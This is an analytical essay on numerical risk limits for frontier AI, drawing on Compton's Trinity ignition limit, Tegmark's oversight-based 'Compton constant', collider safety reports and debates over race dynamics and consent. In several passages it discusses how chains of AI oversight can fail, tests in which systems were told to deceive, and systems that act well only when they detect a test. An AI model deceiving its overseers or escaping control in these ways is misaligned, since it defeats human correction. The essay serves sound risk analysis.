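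The statements are consistent, because 90% is well above 50%. But the later one applies only if nobody restrains the race, whereas the newspaper reported the 90% without that condition. Tegmark told the Guardian that it isn't enough for companies to say "we feel good about it" and that they have to calculate the percentage. By that standard, he should show readers his calculation too. Without it, the 90% is best treated as his credence, like Hubinger's 10%.

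The Compton constant also differs from Compton's figure because it covers any escape from human control, while the physicists feared that everyone would die. Hinton, whom the paper lists among those who expect a loss of control by default, has put the chance of extinction at only 10% to 20%. He can hold both views if he thinks people might survive a loss of control, or that nobody will build superintelligence in time.

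### What a calculated figure would depend on

A number from the oversight model would be correct only if the model's assumptions were. One assumption is that the stronger system is trying to escape, so a failure rate in such a test is the chance of escape given an attempt. If systems that tried to escape succeeded 90% of the time, but only 10% of systems tried, the overall chance of escape would be 9%. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which Tegmark helped to produce, distinguishes assessing whether AI systems could undermine their developers' control from assessing how often and why they would.

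The researchers also told the systems in the tests to behave deceptively. Tegmark and his students point out that the tests may therefore understate what a system could do if training had made it deceptive. The failure rate could overestimate the overall risk, because many systems may never try to escape, and underestimate the risk from those that do.

The model calculates the chance that a whole chain of oversight holds by multiplying the chances for each link. Three links that each hold 90% of the time give a total of about 73%. This assumes that the links fail independently. If all three overseers share a blind spot, they may succeed or fail together, and the total could be as high as 90%. Tegmark and his students say that real dependencies between links could make the errors worse or milder, and they studied the links only one at a time.

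A company also has to assume how far ahead the strongest system will be. The success rates of 9.8% to 51.4% assume a gap of 400 points on a rating scale borrowed from chess, where a player with that advantage would be expected to win about ten games for each one lost. The rates generally fell as the gap grew. Nobody knows how large the gap would be for a superintelligence, so a company could get a reassuring or alarming answer depending on the gap it chose.

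People could also lose control without any AI escaping. The Singapore Consensus counts it as a loss of control when people passively hand over more and more decisions until they have no clear way to regain control. A model of guards and escapees leaves this out. The model also describes only a single round of oversight, though Tegmark and his students propose a separate measure for risk that builds up over repeated rounds.

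The Singapore Consensus recommends trying to estimate the probability that each of the most promising control strategies will succeed, which is a more modest aim than predicting the fate of humanity. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* turns to modelling on the grounds that arguing about people's stated odds has not been productive. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) reports that conditions researchers can observe in current models help predict failures of control in test scenarios. Measuring these conditions could help a company decide which of two models to worry about, but it doesn't give the probability of losing control in the real world.

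Compton's figure is a very demanding standard for any of these methods. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below three in a million, a company would need about a million trials, all representative of the real situation, without a failure. It would also have to allow for mistakes in the model behind its estimate, as Ord and colleagues argued about the collider reports. If there were a 1% chance that the model was badly wrong, the company could meet the limit only if the chance of catastrophe in that case were below 0.03%, and it is hard to imagine how anyone could show that today.

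Tegmark wants companies to calculate the figure anyway, partly for political reasons. He told the Guardian that a figure agreed by several companies would create the "political will" for global safety rules. A high figure might do so, but companies that want to keep building have a reason to choose favourable assumptions. If they all did so, their agreement would mean little. Publishing the calculation would at least let outsiders see which assumptions made the figure low.

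### Limits for aircraft and nuclear reactors

Tegmark and his students want AI to have numerical limits on risk, like those regulators already have for other dangerous machines. They cite two American limits: a fatality rate below one in 100,000 flight hours for civilian aircraft, and less than a one-in-10,000 chance per year of damage to a nuclear reactor's core, which holds the fuel.

Both figures need some care. The source cited for aircraft is a quarterly progress report on a government goal, so the number may be a target rather than a legal requirement. It also seems much too lax for airliners. If it refers to fatal accidents, a plane flying 3,000 hours a year would have about a 3% chance of one each year, and airlines do far better than that. The reactor figure comes from a proposal by the regulator's staff.

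AI companies also could not simply copy these limits. A plane crash kills at most a few hundred people on board, and damage to a reactor core may kill nobody. If a company adopted the reactor limit for an event that would kill all eight billion people, it would be allowing 800,000 expected deaths a year and accepting a probability 33 times Compton's figure.

Regulators can check limits like these because there are records of past failures. Aircraft fly millions of hours, and investigators count the crashes. Core damage is too rare for counting alone to give a reliable estimate, so engineers calculate its probability from the failure rates of parts that fail more often. Suppose a cooling pump fails to start once in a thousand attempts, and so does its backup. If the two failures are unrelated, both pumps will fail together about once in a million attempts.

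Multiplying the probabilities of separate failures gives the wrong answer when the failures share a cause. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami flooded most of the backup generators. The oversight model has the same weakness, because it also measures a probability for each step and multiplies them. AI systems are harder to test than pumps, since they might behave well only when they detect a test.

For extinction by AI there are no crashes to count, and nobody has a list of parts with known failure rates.

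| Standard | Event | Limit | Basis for checking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian aircraft | Fatality | 1 in 100,000 per flight hour | Records of crashes and hours flown |
| Nuclear reactor | Damage to the core | 1 in 10,000 per year | Failure rates of components, combined in a model |
| Compton's figure | Global catastrophe from the bomb tests | 3 in a million | No known calculation of the probability |
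| Compton constant | AI escapes human control | None proposed | A model of AI systems supervising stronger ones |

### What companies publish instead

Nobody in this debate cites an AI company that has published a calculated probability of catastrophe or a numerical limit on the probability it will accept. gcoleman86 (2026), in *The Comet is Visible and Almost Nobody is Looking Up*, says that no AI company has published a Compton constant. This is weak evidence because it comes from a personal blog post that gives no source for the claim, but it is consistent with the executives' habit of giving rough odds in interviews or none at all.

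Companies publish capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they say they will add safeguards or stop. For example, a company might decide that a model able to guide a beginner through making a biological weapon needs much stronger protection against misuse and theft. These thresholds have an advantage over a p(doom) because testers can find out whether a model has the ability. But they don't show how likely a disaster is, which also depends on how the model behaves outside the tests and how well the safeguards work.

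They also bind a company only for as long as it keeps its promise. gcoleman86 reports that the panel behind the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, found that companies had quietly given up earlier promises to pause near dangerous capability levels. (gcoleman86 wrongly calls this the industry "grading itself"; the institute is a non-profit that Tegmark co-founded.) A numerical limit would be just as easy to abandon, though a change from three in a million to one in a thousand might be harder to miss.

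Some companies describe the risk in words. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and safety published in September 2026, rates the risk as "low". A surgeon might call a one-in-a-thousand chance of a complication low, but the same chance of killing everyone would mean eight million expected deaths. Without a number, readers can't tell whether the risk Anthropic calls "low" would have met Compton's standard.

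Describing a risk in words can still be more honest than giving a number that nobody knows how to calculate. Bethe thought the argument against atmospheric ignition was decisive but did not support any meaningful probability. Adding "three in a million" to Anthropic's reasons would not improve them, and if they are bad, it would make them look better. Outsiders need to see the reasons in either case.

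OpenAI's proposal of September 2026 called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A safety case is a structured, documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and it need not end in a probability. The 1946 report on atmospheric ignition was much like a safety case, and a reader who disagreed with it could say which step was wrong.

The timing of a safety case also matters, because a model may become dangerous inside the company before anyone decides whether to release it. But a safety case still requires someone to decide what "safe enough" means, and the company has an interest in the answer. Kent's criticisms of the Brookhaven report came too late to affect the decision the report had supported. Outside critics of an AI company's safety case would need to read it before the training run began.

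## Rival accounts of what the test teaches AI developers, 2025 and 2026

Since the summer of 2025, people on several sides of the AI debate have retold the story of the Trinity test. They disagree about whether the physicists still thought the air might burn when they set off the bomb, or had already worked out that it couldn't.

### Two calls for more research

In an account published in August 2025, Häggström calls the bomb the "one striking predecessor" of the choice AI companies now face, whether to risk everything on the planet. He compares the physicists' closing request for further work with a similar one in OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which described the model as "probably not yet capable" of replicating and gathering resources on its own.

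The similar wording is weak evidence, since scientific papers commonly end with a call for further research. The conclusions also differ in scope. The physicists' argument covered bombs far bigger than the one in New Mexico. OpenAI's conclusion covered a single model, and "not yet" left open that a later model might have the dangerous ability, so someone would have to repeat the work for each new model.

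The order of events also differs, which makes Häggström's warning fit OpenAI better than the Manhattan Project. The physicists wrote their request after the test, so nobody disregarded it by firing the bomb. OpenAI published its caveat together with the model. Häggström also says that advanced models tend to show new abilities for many months after their release, as people found with GPT-4 in the summer of 2023. Some of the missing research therefore happened while the public was already using the model. That did no great harm with GPT-4, which was too weak to cause a catastrophe, but research after release would be useless against a danger that nobody survives long enough to study.

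### Alex Zhao's comment and what the physicists knew

In a comment published with "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026, OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao said the Manhattan Project "thought they might ignite all of the oxygen in the atmosphere" but ran the test anyway. Zhao thinks American AI companies could coordinate with one another, perhaps quite easily, but is much more worried about an arms race with China. Zhao fears that countries competing over AI will take risks like the Manhattan Project's, and that this could destroy key infrastructure or leave humanity without control over its future.

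The physicists were worried about nitrogen, not oxygen. Zhao may have been picturing an ordinary fire, which needs oxygen, but the slip doesn't affect the argument, which depends on whether the physicists still took ignition seriously in July 1945 and whether rivalry made them accept the risk.

An obvious reply to Zhao is that the physicists had already done the calculation. Teller did raise the alarm in 1942, but his colleagues checked his concern and found it groundless, and he put his name to the report that answered it. The scene between Oppenheimer and Groves in Nolan's film is at best a dramatisation.

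This version is closer to the record than Zhao's, but it is slightly overstated. The evidence that the physicists had done the work before the test is mostly second-hand, and even in 1946 they did not say they had excluded every possibility.

Zhao's sentence is fair for 1942 but misleading for the day of the test, partly because of the word "might". Someone who thinks she might have left the oven on stops thinking so once she remembers turning it off, even if she can't prove it to anyone else. In 1942 the physicists thought the air might ignite in the sense that nobody had checked. By July 1945 those who had checked seem to have given the idea no practical weight.

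It is harder to say what everyone else at the test site believed. Fermi's bet suggests people were still joking about ignition. Groves, an army engineer, had to take the physicists' word for it. Everyone known to have worked on the calculation also worked for the project, so if they had all made the same mistake, no outsider could have caught it.

Zhao's claim about rivalry has less support. Germany had surrendered about ten weeks before the test. Compton reportedly preferred Nazi rule to any chance of ending humanity, which is the opposite of what Zhao expects from governments. Even if the war raised the risk Compton would accept from zero to three in a million, that is still far below the "terribly excessive safety risks" Zhao predicts.

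Correcting the history doesn't help AI companies, however, because the more careful the physicists were, the worse the companies look by comparison. If the physicists gambled, a company that builds superintelligence without knowing whether it is safe would be repeating a gamble that happened to turn out well. If they settled the matter before the test, they did something no AI company has done, since nobody has an argument about superintelligence as good as the physicists' argument about heated air. A company that copied their policy of exaggerating the danger would have to assume, for example, that a model that seemed harmless in testing was hiding what it could do.

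### Who has to supply the evidence

The September 2026 commentary in Homeland Security Newswire also presents the physicists as careful. The writer concedes that AI differs from the bomb in obvious ways: it is software, it spreads through open publication rather than through scarce material such as uranium, and private companies are building it rather than a state at war. But the comparison is only with the physicists' discipline in dealing with a hypothesis they couldn't yet rule out, and AI researchers could show the same discipline.

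The commentary applies this to Dario Amodei. In an essay of 12 September, he raised the possibility that a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under a single controller. Homeland Security Newswire accepts that this deserves serious investigation, but calls it an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. Most people can't check what the most advanced models can do and have to trust the developers, who therefore have a particular duty to be careful when they talk about catastrophe.

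It is reasonable to ask Amodei for extraordinary evidence, because he runs one of the few companies with the means to investigate. But the history doesn't support a general rule that whoever raises an alarm must bring such evidence. In 1942 Teller had only a suspicion and some physics that nobody had worked through. His colleagues, who wanted to set off the bomb, tried to show that the air wouldn't burn instead of waiting for him to prove that it would. Where they were unsure what to assume, they chose assumptions that made ignition more likely.

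How much evidence someone should demand depends on what they plan to do with it. If a tenant smells gas, that is enough reason for the caretaker to check the pipes, but he would want better evidence before emptying the building for a month. The calculation at Los Alamos was like checking the pipes, because it took up only part of some physicists' time, while abandoning the bomb in the middle of a war would have been more like emptying the building.

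The commentary's demand for proof matches what Compton reportedly said about stopping, but not how the physicists investigated the risk. Either standard is hard to apply to AI because nobody has found an easy check that would settle the matter. Even Amodei's prediction, which has a deadline of September 2027, will be hard to test. He said that the botnet could happen, so he would not be proved wrong if it hadn't happened by then.

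### Oppenheimer comparisons without the burning air

Many comparisons between AI and the Manhattan Project have nothing to do with ignition. Rebecca Gibbons notes in War on the Rocks (29 September 2026) that analysts have likened AI to electricity, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things, but that the comparison to nuclear weapons has prevailed. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to advanced AI. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". American officials were using the project as a model for the kind of race that Zhao uses it to warn against.

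Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She wants the US government to have time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and a race would leave it less. But she finds one of the parallels useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide whether to release a model that might eventually harm millions. The harm from a model comes later, when other people misuse it, but in both cases many people depend on one person's judgement. Although she is writing about launching weapons, her concern also applies to Compton, who on Buck's account decided for himself how much risk everyone else should run.

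Sam Altman has often been compared with Oppenheimer and has encouraged some of the comparisons. In 2015 he wrote to Musk proposing a Manhattan Project for AI that would recruit about 50 talented people, according to *美媒批OpenAI首席执行官奥尔特曼* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The same year he recommended a biography of Oppenheimer to readers of the *New York Times*. A copy is now prominently displayed in the library at OpenAI's headquarters, according to *Điểm tương đồng giữa Sam Altman và ‘cha đẻ' của bom* on the Vietnamese site Znews.

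*New York Magazine* called Sam Altman the Oppenheimer of our age in 2023. When it promoted the article again on Instagram years later, some readers thought the comparison too kind to Altman. *Είναι ο Σαμ Αλτμαν ο Οπενχάιμερ της εποχής μας;* (ΤΟ ΒΗΜΑ, 2026) quotes one who objected that Oppenheimer at least had moral reservations about how people used his inventions.

These comparisons are about ambition, talent and remorse. Someone who admires Oppenheimer could accept almost any level of risk, or none. Two of Altman's recent statements are more informative about the risks he would accept. According to 凤凰网, he told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that the risk of losing control of AI was unacceptable. In early October he said the world should accept some bad things, including hacking and fraud, for the sake of AI's benefits and people's autonomy.

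Altman can hold both views, since a person may put up with fraud and still refuse to gamble with humanity's future. But if he thinks there is any chance of losing control of the systems OpenAI is building, he has to either accept some of that risk or stop building them. He calls the risk "unacceptable" without giving a probability at which he would stop, whereas Compton set his limit at three in a million.

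The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* draws on a later part of the bomb's history, the argument over who should control it. Days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the magazine's editor, Freda Kirchwey, wrote that humanity would eventually destroy itself unless an international body with real power took charge of the bomb. By October 1945 the magazine had decided that world government was unfeasible for the moment, partly because people feared a possible enemy more than atomic destruction. The article likens this to companies and governments now saying that they can't slow down while others press ahead.

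This is better evidence for Zhao's worry about China than anything that happened at Trinity. In 1945 nobody disputed that the bomb was dangerous, but the attempt to control it still failed because of rivalry. The Nation also points out that AI is more worrying in one way, because an AI that had escaped human control would not need anyone's order to act. During the Cold War somebody always had to give the order to use the bomb, and on a few important occasions somebody refused.

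### The false-alarm argument

Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer*, a column Peggy Noonan wrote for the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2026, discusses ignition because, she says, opponents of federal regulation have been citing it. They point out that Manhattan Project scientists worried about setting fire to the atmosphere and that nothing happened. They conclude that the AI debate has reached the stage of "exotic fears" that accompanies every breakthrough.

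The conclusion doesn't follow, because one false alarm is little evidence that the next will be false, and weapon designers at Los Alamos made the opposite mistake when they underestimated the Castle Bravo bomb. Only survivors can cite these examples, a flaw that Tegmark and Bostrom also found in the collider reports. The Nation makes a similar point about Kirchwey's prediction. The physicists had a reason to dismiss the fear of ignition that didn't depend on the test's outcome. Opponents of regulation would need a comparable reason to dismiss the fear of superintelligence.

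Noonan herself replies that only a few of the scientists were afraid, and that Oppenheimer, who had been concerned at first, overrode them after consulting others and reviewing the calculations. By contrast, she writes, all of AI's inventors and leaders admit that it may cause a physical disaster, but she cites no survey to support this. LeCun, one of the inventors, thinks AI is very unlikely to take over or destroy humanity, though he might well accept that it could cause a smaller disaster.

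The two cases are better compared by what happened to the worry once people had looked into it than by how many people were worried, since in 1942 a single worried physicist was enough to justify doing the calculation. Teller ended up signing a report that called a chain reaction in air impossible. Hinton and Hubinger have spent years working on AI and still think a figure of around 10% is reasonable. This is a better version of Noonan's contrast, but it doesn't prove Hinton and Hubinger right, because they have no calculation that could have changed their minds.

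Her main point is that AI development lacks the government oversight the atomic project had. The US government started and supervised that project, and it controlled nuclear technology in the country afterwards. Private companies started and fund the effort to build advanced AI, and in her view no government answerable to the public oversees them. She adds that the government had reason to hurry in 1945 because it hoped to end the war without an invasion of Japan that could have meant millions of casualties. She sees no such pressure on AI companies, which she accuses of competing for "the fattest IPO". Zhao would presumably answer that the rivalry with China puts enough pressure on them.

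State control gave the public no say over the risk of ignition. The project was secret, so the people supposedly at risk had no chance to object. The officials who supervised it also relied on the scientists building the bomb for their understanding of the physics. People who object to an AI company's plans can at least know that the company exists and learn roughly what it is trying to build.

The government did have the power to halt the whole American effort with one order. Noonan describes an interview in which *Vanity Fair* asked Altman whether he would press a button that paused OpenAI and all its competitors. He answered that "we'll need things like antitrust exemptions" before such discussions could begin. She thinks a "lawyered-up billionaire" was avoiding the question, and she may be right. But companies can break competition law by agreeing with their competitors to hold back a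 product, whereas Los Alamos needed neither a rival's consent nor an exemption to postpone a test.

### Why people build what they fear

In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (November 2026) searched Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* for reasons why AI developers keep building something they think could wipe out humanity. Several of the reasons he found there sounded familiar to him.

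One account is that the bomb was inevitable. Oppenheimer said that people find the deep things in science "because it was possible to find them". If superintelligence is also inevitable, there seems little point in asking whether anyone should build it. But Oppenheimer was talking about discoveries. Some laboratory would probably have discovered fission eventually, whereas turning it into a weapon took, according to Znews, an organisation with tens of thousands of scientists and engineers. And even if the bomb was inevitable, it was still worth finding out whether it would ignite the air.

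Another motive was fear of the enemy. In 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Birmingham, wrote a memorandum on what an atomic bomb could do. They thought it would probably kill large numbers of civilians and so might be unsuitable for Britain to use. But Germany might be developing one, and since no shelter would protect people effectively, they thought the best answer would be to threaten the Germans with the same weapon. A year later James Chadwick, who went on to lead the British mission to the Manhattan Project, concluded that some country was bound to build the bomb. He started taking sleeping pills, and said in 1969 that he had taken them every night since.

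The memorandum shows rivalry overcoming a moral objection, which Zhao's example doesn't. But Frisch and Peierls worried about what the bomb would do in war, two years before Teller raised the possibility of ignition. A British bomb could deter a German one because the British would decide when to use it. A superintelligence that escaped its makers would give them no such protection. Fear of a rival is a good reason to build one only for people who think they can control it, or at least that they are more likely to control it than the rival is.

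Tallarita also describes people who understand a danger without quite believing in it. In 1904 the chemist Frederick Soddy told an audience that anyone who could release the energy inside heavy atoms would have a weapon capable of destroying the Earth, though he didn't think this was likely. Tallarita recognises the same attitude in himself. He read Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence in 2015 and has pestered his friends about the danger for years, but says it hasn't meaningfully affected his life choices. If AI researchers are like him, some of them could sincerely put the chance of extinction at 10% and still go to work without feeling that they were gambling with anyone's life.

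### The missing colliders

Colliders hardly appear in this dispute. Häggström recognises only one striking predecessor, the bomb, and neither Zhao's remarks about the Manhattan Project nor Noonan's column mentions RHIC or the LHC. The bomb is the more obvious comparison because it is associated with a war and a famous film, and because Compton gave an estimate of the risk that people can compare with an AI executive's.

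But Brookhaven is a better example than the test for warning AI developers against going ahead on an unfinished safety argument. Nobody can say exactly what the physicists had worked out by July 1945, whereas the Brookhaven panel's report, Kent's criticisms and the panel's retreat are all on record. The laboratory also could have waited, because it had no enemy to beat or invasion to prevent.

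## Whether the precedent permits or forbids building frontier AI

The bomb and both colliders went ahead, and the world survived. These precedents show that people tolerated the risk, but not that they were right to take it, just as driving home safely after six drinks doesn't show that it was all right to drive. The same limit applies if someone who wants to build superintelligence cites them as proof that responsible scientists sometimes run a small risk of catastrophe.

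The same gap weakens the argument for stopping. Compton's limit of three in a million is only what one man said he would tolerate, and he may have been too strict or too lax. Citing him is effective against people who already think he was right, because they have to explain why an AI company should get a looser limit. Persuading anyone else takes a moral argument that doesn't depend on the precedent.

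### No action is free of risk

One argument for permitting frontier AI is that a rule against any risk at all would forbid everything. Häggström, who wants AI companies to stop, agrees that it would. He says that even crossing a street has some chance of setting off events that end in global catastrophe, as the wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 led to the First World War. He wouldn't object if a taxi driver proposed a manoeuvre with a 1-in-10³⁰ chance of killing everyone in the car.

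So the limit has to be above zero, but that doesn't show that it can be 10%. Häggström also imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing you and your family. You would refuse, even though you accepted a small risk by getting into the taxi.

A risk limit that looks tolerable for one release may also be intolerable over many. Häggström points out that if each new model were allowed a 2% risk of causing human extinction, humanity would probably be extinct after a few dozen releases. If the risks are independent, the chance of extinction passes 50% at the 35th release. They may not be independent, since each harmless release could be a sign that such systems are safer than people feared. But a harmless release is less reassuring when every model is more capable than the last.

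### Aaronson's Faust parameter

The 2% comes from Scott Aaronson, who wrote about it in February 2023 while spending a year at OpenAI working on safety. *Should GPT exist?* responds to people who wanted to shut down systems like ChatGPT. Aaronson gave curiosity as a central reason for keeping them. For the first time, humans had something nonhuman to talk to, and as far as he knew it had killed nobody. He worried that if people called every rude chatbot a dangerous failure, the public would stop listening before the serious problems arrived. A ban would also need government force or strong social pressure, which have dangers of their own.

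He then suggested that a far more capable model might prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, or explain what came before the Big Bang. He defined a person's Faust parameter as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in order for everyone to learn the answers to all of humanity's greatest questions, insofar as those questions have answers. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

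This is narrower than Häggström's version, which isn't tied to any particular benefit. Aaronson was stating the risk he would accept in exchange for knowledge he assumed was certain to arrive. A real model offers only a chance of some answers, so by his own reasoning it should justify a smaller risk. A 2% risk is also very high. If the catastrophe killed everyone alive, it would mean 160 million expected deaths.

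Häggström says Aaronson accepts the 2% because AI might save humanity from other threats. Aaronson did hope for that, and described himself as a pessimist about climate change, war and the survival of democracy long before the recent advances in AI. But this was a separate argument, and he put numbers on it only in a second post the following month.

Some readers mistook Aaronson's Faust parameter for his p(doom). He replied in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, putting the chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction at about 2%. He thought it about as likely, or perhaps more likely, to play a central part in saving humanity. Even before AI, he had thought the risk of an existential catastrophe in the coming century was "way higher than 2%", from causes such as nuclear war and ecosystem collapse. On balance he favoured going ahead, with extreme caution.

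### When accepting 2% lowers the total risk

A person can accept a new risk and be safer overall, as someone does by taking a medicine with a rare fatal side effect. Let b be the chance that humanity dies out this century without advanced AI, a the chance that AI kills everyone, and s the share of the other risks that AI removes if it doesn't. If AI either kills everyone early or starts removing the other risks early, then

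total risk with AI = a + (1 − a) × b × (1 − s)

Suppose the other extinction risks come to 10% and AI would halve them. With a 2% risk from AI itself, the total is 2% plus 98% of 5%, or 6.9%, so building AI makes extinction less likely. If AI removed only a tenth of the other risks, the total would rise to 10.8%, and building it would make extinction more likely.

The table shows how much of the other risk AI would have to remove just to break even.

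| Extinction risk without AI | Share AI must remove if its own risk is 2% | Share AI must remove if its own risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 5% | 39% | Impossible |
| 10% | 18% | All of it |
| 20% | 8% | 44% |

Aaronson's figures don't settle whether AI passes this test. He gave the 2% for extinction, but his larger background figure was for existential catastrophe. His description of the end of civilisation included survivors arguing around a fire about what had caused it. A nuclear war that left survivors would be terrible but wouldn't count towards b. If the risk of extinction from everything else is below 2%, a 2% risk from AI can't lower the total. If AI is exactly as likely to save humanity as to destroy it, the case for building it has to rest on its other benefits.

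The table also compares building AI only with never building it, but a developer could wait. If the other risks come to 10% over a century and are spread evenly, waiting ten years adds at most about one percentage point to the total risk. Waiting would be worth it if safety research in those years cut the risk from AI from 2% to below 1%, or from 10% to below 9%. A developer who relies on this argument therefore has to show that AI would lower the total risk and that waiting wouldn't lower it further.

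### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Superintelligence could have benefits besides preventing extinction. Bostrom (*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, 2026) argues that building it is less like playing Russian roulette than like having risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them, including ageing.

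His simplest model gives the average person 40 more years of life without superintelligence. With it, people would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they lived, which works out at about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%, which is still more than 100,000 times Compton's.

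Bostrom also considers waiting while the technology becomes safer. In most of his cases, the best delay is no more than a few years. A long wait is best only when the risk starts very high and safety research reduces it at a moderate pace. If research moves fast, a short wait is enough, and if it moves very slowly, waiting barely lowers the risk. He suggests moving quickly until the technology exists, then perhaps pausing briefly before using it fully.

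The calculation covers only people alive today. In the online discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a reply that appears to be Bostrom's describes this as one element of a more complex ethics, not the view he would endorse all things considered. The paper says that its analysis doesn't imply any particular policy. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds such disclaimers inadequate because policymakers may take the conclusion literally. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000.

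Bostrom could answer that people are confused about their own interests, but an average life expectancy hides how unevenly the outcomes are spread. At a 97% risk, people lose their remaining decades in nearly all possible futures, and the other few per cent contain all the gain. He allows for people who value extra years less the more they have, and finds that this makes launching at once less attractive. He also accepts that the old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young. A child of eight with good prospects and a dying woman of 80 would not choose to take the same risk, but a developer would be imposing it on both.

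### Whether AI's benefits could raise Compton's limit

The opposite argument is that if Compton, during a world war, would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, a company seeking profit or scientific glory should not accept a chance of several per cent. This is persuasive only if the benefits of AI are not vastly greater than those of the bomb.

Suppose Compton thought the bomb would save a million lives. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945. If he had cared only about the expected number of deaths, he could have accepted an extinction risk of about one in 2,300. His reported limit was about 145 times stricter. Unless he chose that limit loosely, he must have thought extinction was much worse than the same number of separate deaths.

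If the acceptable risk rises in proportion to the number of lives saved, an AI that would save 100 million people could carry a risk of three in 10,000. For the acceptable risk to reach 10%, the AI would have to save 33 billion people, more than four times everyone alive. By this calculation, even an extraordinary medical breakthrough wouldn't justify the risk that some developers estimate.

Counting years of life reverses the result. If a million lives saved in the war meant 40 million years of life, Bostrom's 1,360 extra years for each of eight billion people would be a gain about 270,000 times as large, which would raise the limit well above 10%. So the contrast with Compton doesn't refute someone who shares Bostrom's hopes, though a critic can reasonably ask how likely those extra years are and why people couldn't have them a little later at a lower risk. Few companies offer their customers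 such a gain, however, and the contrast is much harder to answer if the gain is a better product or a higher share price.

### A rival may build it first

Many developers who fear AI say they keep building it because someone worse would do so if they stopped. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, his former colleague Samuel Marks agreed that developers believe AI could cause extinction. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Marks said they continue because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He added that the more senior people at the companies were more worried.

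Fear of a German bomb was a reason to build one first, but not to risk igniting the atmosphere. If a nuclear explosion could ignite the air, a German test would have done so just as surely as an American one, so testing first would have saved nobody. The sensible course would have been to make sure the Germans knew of the danger. Likewise, being first to build a superintelligence that nobody could control would save nobody, and the sensible course would be to make sure rivals knew that. When people raise competition with China, Häggström makes the related point that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be any keener than American ones to destroy the world.

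A developer can reply that it would be more careful than its rivals. Suppose a reckless company is going to build a superintelligence with a 10% risk of disaster. A careful company whose version would carry a 6% risk joins the race and has an even chance of winning it. If its arrival changes nothing else, the overall risk falls to 8%. But the reckless company may hurry when it sees a competitor. If both companies then cut corners and their risks rise to 14% and 9%, the overall risk is 11.5%, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out.

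The history of the companies suggests that this happens. According to Häggström, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and later xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each group may have been right about the one before it, and the result was four companies in the race instead of one. Häggström stresses that explaining their behavior doesn't excuse it. He compares the companies to people who always choose what suits them when everyone would be better off if they all held back.

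Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had studied the risk of AI takeover for years, thinks joining can still be right. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he explained in November 2025 why he was taking a job there. He judged that Anthropic probably did more good than harm, despite its part in speeding up the race, because a leading company can do useful things that outsiders can't, such as setting an example in testing for danger, sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation. He felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. He admitted that he was less sure of his judgment than he would like, and he was not neutral, since he was about to work for the company.

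He also distinguished the effect of a company from the effect of one employee. Someone working on safety may do good at a company that does harm overall, as a doctor may do good in the army of a country fighting an unjust war. This could justify Evan Hubinger's work at Anthropic without justifying what the company does.

The race can therefore excuse a single developer even when the developers together are doing something terrible. But anyone who claims this excuse implies that they would rather not race, and should welcome a way to stop. There is some evidence that people in the industry would. Nolan reports that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed the July 2026 letter asking for tools to slow down automated AI development. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he favoured voluntary slowdowns and binding rules for every company. About a week earlier, OpenAI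 had started training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

Bostrom warns that a badly designed halt could push research into countries that take less care, or into secret military projects. It could also make later progress dangerously sudden if chips and methods kept improving during the pause. He is more favourable to a leading company using up its own lead on safety work, which needs no treaty and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he thinks today's leads are only a few months, so a company acting alone could gain little time.

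The bomb project also shows that a race can continue after the reason for it is gone. The physicists began because they feared a German bomb, but Germany surrendered before the test and the work continued. A developer who justifies building frontier AI by pointing to a rival should say in advance what the rival would have to do for the developer to stop.

### People who have not agreed to the risk

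Unlike Häggström's taxi driver, who asks his passengers whether they want to jump the bridge, AI companies have not asked the eight billion people they may be putting at risk.

Informed consent is the obvious remedy, but it is hard to extend from medicine, where a patient can refuse an operation, to projects that affect everyone. If each person could refuse on behalf of the world and one in a million objected, 8,000 people could each stop a project. Almost nothing large would go ahead, since airports and power stations also put the people near them at some risk. But the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that anything less than a veto shouldn't count as informed consent, because it takes away each person's right to opt out.

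Häggström therefore gives up on individual consent and asks for collective consent instead. In 2025 he said this would need elections fought largely over AI risk, with voters who understood the subject. Replying to Bostrom in 2026, he asked for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. He complains that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. The omission is serious in a comparison with surgery, because a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient even to save her life.

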